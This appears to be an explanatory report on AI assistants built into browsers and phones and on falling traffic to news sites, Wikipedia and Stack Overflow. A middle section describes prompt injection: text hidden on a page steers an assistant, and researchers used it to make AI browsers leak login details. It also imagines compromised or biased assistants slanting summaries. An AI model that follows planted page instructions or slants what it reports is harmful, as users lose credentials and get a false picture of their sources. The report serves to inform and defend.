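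After complaints from customers, Microsoft said in March that it would remove "unnecessary Copilot entry points" from Windows, starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad, according to ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows*. In July, Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026) still listed "integrating AI where it’s most meaningful" among the company's commitments. Users' objections can therefore slow the spread of assistants, at least where the assistant is conspicuous and of little use. But removing a button from Notepad doesn't affect how people find information. The browser matters much more for that, and Microsoft added features there.

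### What the end of ChatGPT Atlas suggests

OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025 and closed it on August 9, 2026. The closure gives some support to the view that assistants won't take over browsing. OpenAI could not, or chose not to, keep the browser going for a year, even though its chatbot had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's James Sun said the company had built the replacement features on lessons from Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser". His wording suggests that switching browsers was a lot to ask, which fits the evidence that people tend to keep the search engine they already have.

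OpenAI closed the Atlas browser but kept its functions. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app for longer tasks and to a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for help inside Chrome. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that the app has its own browser and a second one on OpenAI's servers, where agents work remotely. People no longer need to change browsers to have ChatGPT read pages for them, so the closure may well increase the number who use it this way. When an agent uses the remote browser, none of its reading happens on the user's computer.

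The second interpretation seems stronger because it is based on what OpenAI built next. The first depends on the reason for the closure, and low demand is only one possible reason. The Next Web links the closure to a wider effort to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic.

The extension is useful to someone worried about a compromised assistant because it puts a second company's model in the same browser. A Chrome user can ask both Gemini and ChatGPT to summarize the regulator's decision and see whether only one of them leaves out the fine. However, two companies can then read the page.

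The closure also shows that relying on a new browser can put bookmarks at risk, and they are one of the safest ways to reach a source directly. OpenAI gave users about 30 days' notice, and bookmarks did not transfer automatically, so anyone who missed the deadline could have lost theirs.

### How these assistants have failed

The best-known failure involved notification summaries, which appear without the user asking a question. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed a group of BBC news alerts into one line on the iPhone's lock screen. The line falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of a US health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. It complained, and about a month later Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple brought them back later in 2025, with a warning that summarizing could change the meaning of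 a headline.

This was an ordinary mistake, not a compromise. But the BBC's alerts had reached the phone intact, and the falsehood appeared only when they were summarized there, under the BBC's name. A reader who trusted the BBC had more reason to believe it than if a chatbot had made the same claim. The falsehood was noticed because it was startling and the BBC could easily disprove it. A summary that merely left out a fine against a company would have drawn far less attention. The incident doesn't show how often such summaries go wrong.

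Web pages can also steer an assistant that reads them. A language model receives the user's request and the page's text together, and it doesn't always distinguish the user's instructions from the page's. Hiding instructions in a page to exploit this is known as prompt injection. The Next Web reports that researchers tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' login details. In 123 test cases that Anthropic ran on its own Chrome extension and published in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defenses and 11.2% of the time with them. Both figures are more than a year old, and later models are better at resisting such attacks. Google says it trains the models in Chrome to detect known threats of this kind.

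Security researchers mostly worry that text planted on a page could lead to stolen passwords and unauthorized purchases, but it could also change an assistant's summary. Planted text, otherwise mainly a problem for search and answer engines, would then also affect people who visit pages directly. The attacker would need to get text onto a page that the assistant reads. An internet provider can't write on the regulator's website, but it can post comments on a forum, and it controls its own pages. If a customer shares both the regulator's decision and the provider's press release with an assistant, hidden text in the press release might influence what the assistant reports about the decision. When one source is much more trustworthy than the others, sharing only that tab is safer.

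### Turning the assistant off

Most of these assistants are optional. Gemini in Chrome reads pages only for people who have opted in. They can turn off its button, the sharing of the current tab and the permission to browse in Chrome's settings, under "AI innovations" and then "Gemini in Chrome". Chrome Story's *How to disable the Gemini side panel in Google Chrome* (2026) notes that users can't uninstall Gemini completely, because it is part of Chrome. These settings don't remove AI Overviews, which are part of Google's search page rather than the browser. Apple's new features work only for people who enable Apple Intelligence, its AI software.

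An off switch works only if the company honors it, and an update can move or remove it. Secretly reading pages after a user has turned the assistant off would be far more serious than slanting a summary, and riskier for the company, since researchers can often detect unexpected traffic from a browser. The switch therefore protects well against a biased model, or an operator that wants to slant answers without being caught, but less well against a company willing to break its own privacy rules.

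Some browsers leave out AI assistants or let users block them. Vivaldi, a Norwegian company, said in August 2025 that it would not add a chatbot or AI summaries to its browser until there were more rigorous ways of making them. In February 2026, Mozilla added a single switch to Firefox that blocks its current and future AI features. Neither measure affects the operating system, so a Mac user reading in Vivaldi can still ask Siri about the page, but can avoid the assistant by not asking.

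The European Union is an exception for now. Google's list of places where adults can use Gemini in Chrome doesn't include any of the 27 member states. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that Siri AI won't be on iPhones or iPads there either, though it is available on Macs. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, saying that regulators would require it to give rival assistants the same deep access to a user's device as Siri, and that they rejected its proposal to route this access through an intermediary. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that the EU, in turn, blames Apple.

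Apple has an obvious interest in keeping rivals out, but its security argument is somewhat convincing, given how often researchers have hijacked assistants in tests. If Siri were compromised, opening the system would let people replace it with an assistant from a company they trusted more. But it could also give more companies access to everything on the screen, and a user might install a worse assistant.

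### Using a second device

Using a separate device avoids an assistant without relying on a setting to turn it off. The customer opens the regulator's decision at the same address on both devices and compares the full pages rather than summaries of them. If the paragraph about the fine appears on only one device, either something on the other device has changed the page or the website is sending different versions to different visitors. If the paragraph appears on both but not in the assistant's summary, the assistant has left it out, though the omission may be innocent.

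The second device helps most when it has a different operating system and browser, and when the user hasn't signed in with the same account. An iPad is a poor check on an iPhone because both run Siri AI and Apple synchronizes Siri conversations between them. An older phone, such as an iPhone 14, can be better than a new one because Siri AI requires at least an iPhone 15 Pro. Phones eventually stop receiving security updates and are then unsafe for anything that needs a password, but reading a public decision doesn't need one. A library computer would work just as well.

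A second device can't correct errors that occurred before the page reached it. If the regulator's website is wrong, or a search engine has buried the decision, both screens will show the same thing. Checking on a second device also takes effort, so few people would do it for every answer. It makes most sense when the user has already found an important page and is unsure only whether the assistant has described it fairly.

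## How fast the alternatives are shrinking

Comparing a page on two devices works only while somebody still publishes it. A regional newspaper that reported the internet provider's fine needs readers who see its advertisements or pay for it, and AI answers may be drawing them away. A source's audience, income and output of new material can shrink at different speeds, and so can people's skill at searching and judging what they find. The newspaper might lose half its visitors from Google within two years, pay its reporters from other income for several more, and keep its old articles online long after it stops reporting.

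### How one loss can lead to another

When a site gets fewer visits, it earns less from advertising or, if volunteers write it, has fewer potential contributors. It then publishes less, which gives people less reason to visit. The evidence for the early steps of this loop is much better than the evidence for the later ones.

| Link in the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI answers reduce visits to other sites | Measured in a randomized experiment |
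| Fewer visits reduce income | Reported by individual companies |
| Fewer users mean fewer volunteer contributions | Measured on the programming forum Stack Overflow, only expected on Wikipedia |
| Less income means less new material | Inferred from job cuts |
| Less new material reduces visits | Inferred |

When lost visits lead to cuts that drive away more readers, the total loss depends on how large each round of losses is relative to the one before. Suppose a newspaper loses 10 of every 100 visits, the resulting cuts drive away another 4, further cuts drive away 1.6, and so on. Its losses would level off at about 17 of every 100 visits (10 / (1 − 0.4)). If each round were as large as the one before, the newspaper would keep losing readers until it closed. Nobody seems to have measured this feedback for any publisher, so talk of a "death spiral" is premature.

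McKay and Spina (2026) describe a related loop in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*. Sites that lose visitors block AI companies' crawlers, while sites with misinformation seldom do, so answer engines have worse pages to draw on. Cloudflare, which serves at least 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites, planned to block AI crawlers by default from September 15 on pages with advertising. McKay and Spina conclude that up to 30% of top sites will vanish from AI Overviews. That is an upper limit because many pages carry no advertising and site owners can change the default.

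### Visits

Most of the figures on news traffic come from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits for publishers. Google Search sent 33% fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, and 38% fewer in the United States, according to Reuters Institute figures reported in The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026). *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that the decline has since reached 40% in Chartbeat's latest annual figures.

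Half-lives make such rates easier to compare. If a quantity loses a share d over T years and keeps falling at the same rate, the time it takes to halve is:

half-life = T × ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

| What is shrinking | Loss | Half-life at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search visits to news sites, to November 2025 | 33% in a year | 1.7 years |
| Google Search visits to news sites, to July 2026 | 40% in a year | 1.4 years |
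| All visits to the 50 largest US news sites | 37% in two years | 3.0 years |
| People's page views on Wikipedia | 8% in a year | 8.3 years |
| All page views on sites that Chartbeat measures | 5.9% in a year | 11.4 years |
| Web pages from 2013 that still exist | 38% in ten years | 14.5 years |

The last row, which uses the Pew finding on vanished pages, shows why traffic is a poor measure of whether a source exists. A regulator's decision remains available when fewer people read it. A newspaper is more fragile because it has fixed costs. It may survive a long decline in visits and then close suddenly when its income no longer covers its reporters' pay.

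Chartbeat's total has barely moved because readers are arriving in other ways. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) describes a 6% fall as normal after 2024, a year of many elections. Visits with no recorded origin, such as those from emails and messaging apps, grew from 7% of the total in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. Southern reports that direct visits have grown too. People who go straight to a publisher or follow a link from a friend don't depend on a search company to get there.

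The largest US news sites are doing much worse. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an analysis by the trade publication Press Gazette comparing July 2026 with July 2024. CNN's visits from unpaid search results fell by 61%. But July 2024 was an exceptional month for US news, with an attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, so the 37% fall in the table exaggerates the underlying trend.

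Small publishers may be losing search visitors fastest. *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (Axios, 2026) reports that sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views lost 60% of their search traffic over two years, while those with more than 100,000 lost 22%. At those rates, search traffic halves every 1.5 years for the smaller sites and every 5.6 years for the larger ones. This matters because a small outlet may be the only source for a local fact, such as a regional provider's fine. However, *The Traffic Pool Is Shrinking* (Forrester, 2026) cites an analysis of 10,000 US websites in which the typical small site held steady and large sites and publishers lost most. Both findings could be right, because that analysis covered many kinds of site, whereas the Chartbeat sample behind the Axios figures consists largely of publishers.

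Wikipedia is losing readers more slowly than news sites are losing search visitors. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, estimated that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. The foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and AI summaries in search results. McKay and Spina cite a supporting study, which found that traffic to each language edition dropped as Google introduced AI summaries in that language.

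### Why one year's rate may not last

The estimated rate depends heavily on the period measured. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, notes that the 40% fall in the year to July 2026 was twice as steep as the previous year's. An annual fall of about 20% gives a half-life of 3.1 years, so the same calculation in the summer of 2025 would have given a half-life more than double the current estimate.

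Traditional search, which people use to look things up, declined as a source of visits to news publishers even while search's overall share held steady. According to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*, search supplied 19% of visits to 565 US and British news publishers in July 2025, about the same as in early 2019. That figure includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, which had overtaken traditional search as a source of visitors.

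The fall may already be slowing in North America. Rijo (2026) reports in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* that search's share of page views was 21% in the third quarter of 2025, 16% in the fourth, and then 13%, 13% and 12%. Nearly all of the drop happened within six months. In Africa, the share rose from 41% to 46% over the year.

Click rates that Agarwal and Sen measured with and without AI Overviews suggest that the feature removes about one unpaid click in six across all desktop searches. News sites have lost a much larger share of their search visitors, so chatbots, changes in Google's ranking or weaker interest in news probably explain some of the difference.

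### What people do after they start using ChatGPT

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analyzed browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People went on to other websites in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. The gap partly reflects different uses, since many ChatGPT sessions, such as requests to draft an email, involve no web search. But 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never opened an outside website from it in those ten months.

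Households that started using ChatGPT searched slightly more on Google, Bing and Yahoo at first, but 20 to 30 weeks after starting, they searched about 39% less than before. The control group was households that started later. However, households chose when to start, and whatever led them to try ChatGPT could also have changed how they searched.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on February 5, 2025, which allowed a better test. Shi and colleagues compared households that gained access that day with previous users of Gemini. Conventional searches showed no detectable change overall, but households that had searched relatively little before the change made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 36%. People with the least practice at searching may therefore be the first to stop.

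Those data end in July 2025, and ChatGPT has grown a lot since then. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's November 2026 claim that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many web searches as Google.

### Money, volunteers and new material

Some companies have linked cuts to lost search visitors. Reach, Britain's largest commercial news publisher, reported in July that visits from Google had fallen 55% in a year. It halved its interim dividend and told investors it no longer assumed a recovery, according to PPC Land's *Publishers threaten to cut Google off* (2026). UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* links a 55% fall in Business Insider's search traffic to its decision to cut 21% of its staff, and reports that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026.

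These are cuts and sales, not closures. A company in trouble also has reason to blame Google instead of its own decisions. Business Insider's fall began in April 2022, two years before Google introduced AI Overviews to US users. American newspapers were closing long before that, mainly because advertising and readers moved online. More than a third of those that existed in 2005 were gone by 2024.

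Subscriptions may not be making up the loss. In the Reuters Institute's latest survey, the share of people who pay for online news across 20 countries was unchanged at 17%. With fewer visits, newspapers also have fewer chances to persuade casual readers to subscribe.

Wikipedia depends on donors and volunteers. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's prediction that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" and fewer people may donate. Seets and colleagues counted more than 600,000 accounts that had edited in the past 30 days, but a single count can't show whether that number is falling. Automated visitors add to Wikipedia's costs without becoming donors or editors. They made 88 billion page views in 2025, nearly half as many as people make in an average year.

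Stack Overflow provides the clearest evidence that AI can reduce the supply of new material. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to the other forums. At that rate, it would halve every 1.2 years. The decline extended beyond poor or elementary posts.

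By the end of 2025, Stack Exchange's public database showed fewer than 5,000 new Stack Overflow questions a month, down from a peak of about 200,000 in 2014. AI can't explain the whole decline, which began before ChatGPT. Stack Overflow's millions of old answers are still online, so programmers can use them to check ChatGPT's answers about old software, but there may be no human answers about software released this year.

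### Whether people lose the skill of searching

Even if good sources survive, they are of little use to a person who can't choose good search terms or recognize an unreliable page. Experiments suggest that AI answers leave people with a shallower understanding than searching does. Melumad and Yun (*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, 2025) asked people to research everyday subjects, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, with either a chatbot or ordinary web links, and then write advice for a friend. Those who had used the chatbot put in less effort and wrote shorter, more generic advice, even when both groups had seen the same facts.

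In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 students to investigate whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe. Students who used ChatGPT found the task easier than those who used Google, but justified their recommendations less well.

Both experiments measured what people took from a single task. To show a loss of skill, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again. Bastani and colleagues did this in mathematics with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Compared with the control group, students who practiced with a standard chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

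The same thing could happen with searching, but nobody seems to have tested how well people can find and judge sources after a year of using an answer engine. Habits can return quickly, as they did when Agarwal and Sen took AI Overviews away from people after two weeks. But those people had learned to search years earlier. Teenagers who start with answer engines may never learn to search, which would be harder to reverse than being out of practice.

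### The argument that people lose alternatives step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing it. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and pass on ideas. When AI can do more of this at lower cost, organizations that use it outcompete those that don't. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but an institution that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make it do so.

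The systems also affect one another. A company that grows rich through automation can spend more on lobbying, and AI-written news can influence how voters see the laws that result. Kulveit and colleagues expect turning back to become increasingly hard, because the institutions that could help people do it will have changed too.

This argument gives a reason to doubt that money from AI companies will preserve independent sources. Suppose a newspaper loses most of its readers but survives by licensing its articles to the companies behind answer engines. It keeps its reporters and still reports the provider's fine. But its main customers are now the companies whose answers people might want to check, and it could lose a contract if it investigates one of them.

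People often pay to keep things that the market would not. Taxes support libraries, donations support Wikipedia, and voters could decide to fund local reporting in the same way. That protection depends on people keeping their money and political influence, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. So far, the evidence on news traffic supports only the early part of the argument, in which people choose a convenient substitute and the older service loses income. It doesn't show that people can no longer reverse the change.

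### Reasons the decline may stop

The Reuters Institute's survey found that the use of chatbots for news is growing more slowly than other uses of AI. Even after the increase, only 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week.

*Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an interview in which Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google's search business, said that people "want AI and the web". Reid said AI can easily replace a page that gives the time in Japan, but people who love fashion will still want to read other people's opinions. Google has an interest in reassuring publishers and regulators, but the distinction seems sound. It offers little comfort for fact-checking, though. Most readers want one fact from a regulator's notice of a fine and will never return, so the notice is more like the page about the time in Japan than a fashion blog.

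Licensing brings some publishers substantial income. The *Wall Street Journal* valued OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, at more than $250 million over five years. Small newspapers have much less to bargain with, and McKay and Spina report that schemes to charge crawlers for each page have not caught on.

Older media have often survived despite predictions that they would disappear. Radio lost its evening audience to television but survived because it could do something television could not. It turned to music, news and listeners in cars, and it was still available when the power failed in Spain. Other services did disappear. Western Union sent its last telegram in 2006, and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stopped printing in 2012, though it continues online. Publishers that find out new facts are in a similar position to radio, since an answer engine can't repeat news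 of a fine until somebody reports it, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for their work.

### When links might stop being the default

Forrester (2026), in *The SERP Stops Being the Default Between 2028 and 2030* (a SERP is a search engine results page), predicts that during those years Google will stop showing a ranked page of links as its first response to most queries. Forrester, a search consultant, expects the change in the United States first, and in Britain and the EU at least a year later. The links would still be available one click away. Forrester's company measures how often businesses appear in AI answers, so it would gain from this change, as Forrester acknowledges.

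Google can already separate links from AI answers, using a "Web" filter that puts the links on a page of their own. The share of US searches with AI Overviews rose from 15% to 43% in a year. AI Mode has a billion monthly users, but few people start there. It accounted for only 0.34% of Google searches between January and April 2026, according to Similarweb data cited by Forrester.

Google has said that AI Mode queries more than double every quarter. If AI Mode's share of searches doubled each quarter from 0.34%, it would pass half of all searches after a little over seven quarters, around the start of 2028. That is consistent with Forrester's dates, but growth from such a small base rarely continues at the same pace.

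Google has a financial incentive to delay replacing links with AI answers. Its search revenue growth fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, according to *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026). A Google executive said that AI Mode's lower earnings per query were one of several causes. The incentive to delay will disappear when advertisements in AI answers earn as much as those beside links.

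The forecast's direction is therefore plausible, but its dates are little more than educated guesses about Google's finances. Google also says it has no plan to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches. The change may matter less than its date suggests, because nearly half of searches already return an AI answer with the links, usually above them.

Estimates of how much AI Mode reduces visits to other websites vary widely. Similarweb found that 1.6% to 2.5% of AI Mode queries led to a visit to another site, compared with 17% to 19% of traditional searches, which would mean a drop of about 90%. In an experiment by Agarwal and Sen that sent every search to AI Mode, clicks per search fell by only about a third. The experiment is probably the better guide to what would happen if AI Mode became the default, since people who choose AI Mode may be those who want an answer without links. But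 many participants dropped out, and the experiment counted a whole conversation as one search.

### How long each route would take to rebuild

If people discovered in 2030 that they needed the older routes again, some would return much sooner than others. These are rough estimates:

| Route | What might have gone | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Web search at an existing company | The page of plain links | Days |
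| An independent search engine | The index | One year to more than ten |
| Local newspapers | Reporters, their contacts and paying readers | Several years |
| Wikipedia and forums | Active contributors | Probably many years |
| Public libraries | Staff and visitors | About five years |
| Stored copies and local models | The user's own copy | Hours, if someone still shares the file |
| Friends and colleagues | People who learned from other sources | Weeks to years, depending on the subject |
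| Search skills | Practice | Perhaps weeks for adults, years for those who never learned |

At Brave's crawling rate, a search index the size of Brave's takes a little over a year to build, and one the size of Google's in 2020 would take eleven years. A new search engine would also need users, whose clicks help it rank pages.

The estimate for libraries is based on how visits recovered after the pandemic kept people away. Visits to US public libraries grew by roughly 14% a year between 2022 and fiscal 2024, and at that pace they would return to their 2019 level about five years after the low point. These libraries still had their buildings and books, so a library system that had closed its branches would need longer.

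Wikipedia's text could be back online within hours because so many people have copies, but its contributors would be much harder to replace. They took 25 years to write roughly seven million articles in English, and without them a copy would soon be out of date.

Stored encyclopedias and local models are the easiest alternatives to restore, but they don't contain this week's news, such as a regulator fining an internet provider. People will learn of the fine only if the regulator publishes its decision and a reporter notices it, and a town that has lost its newspaper may wait years for another reporter.
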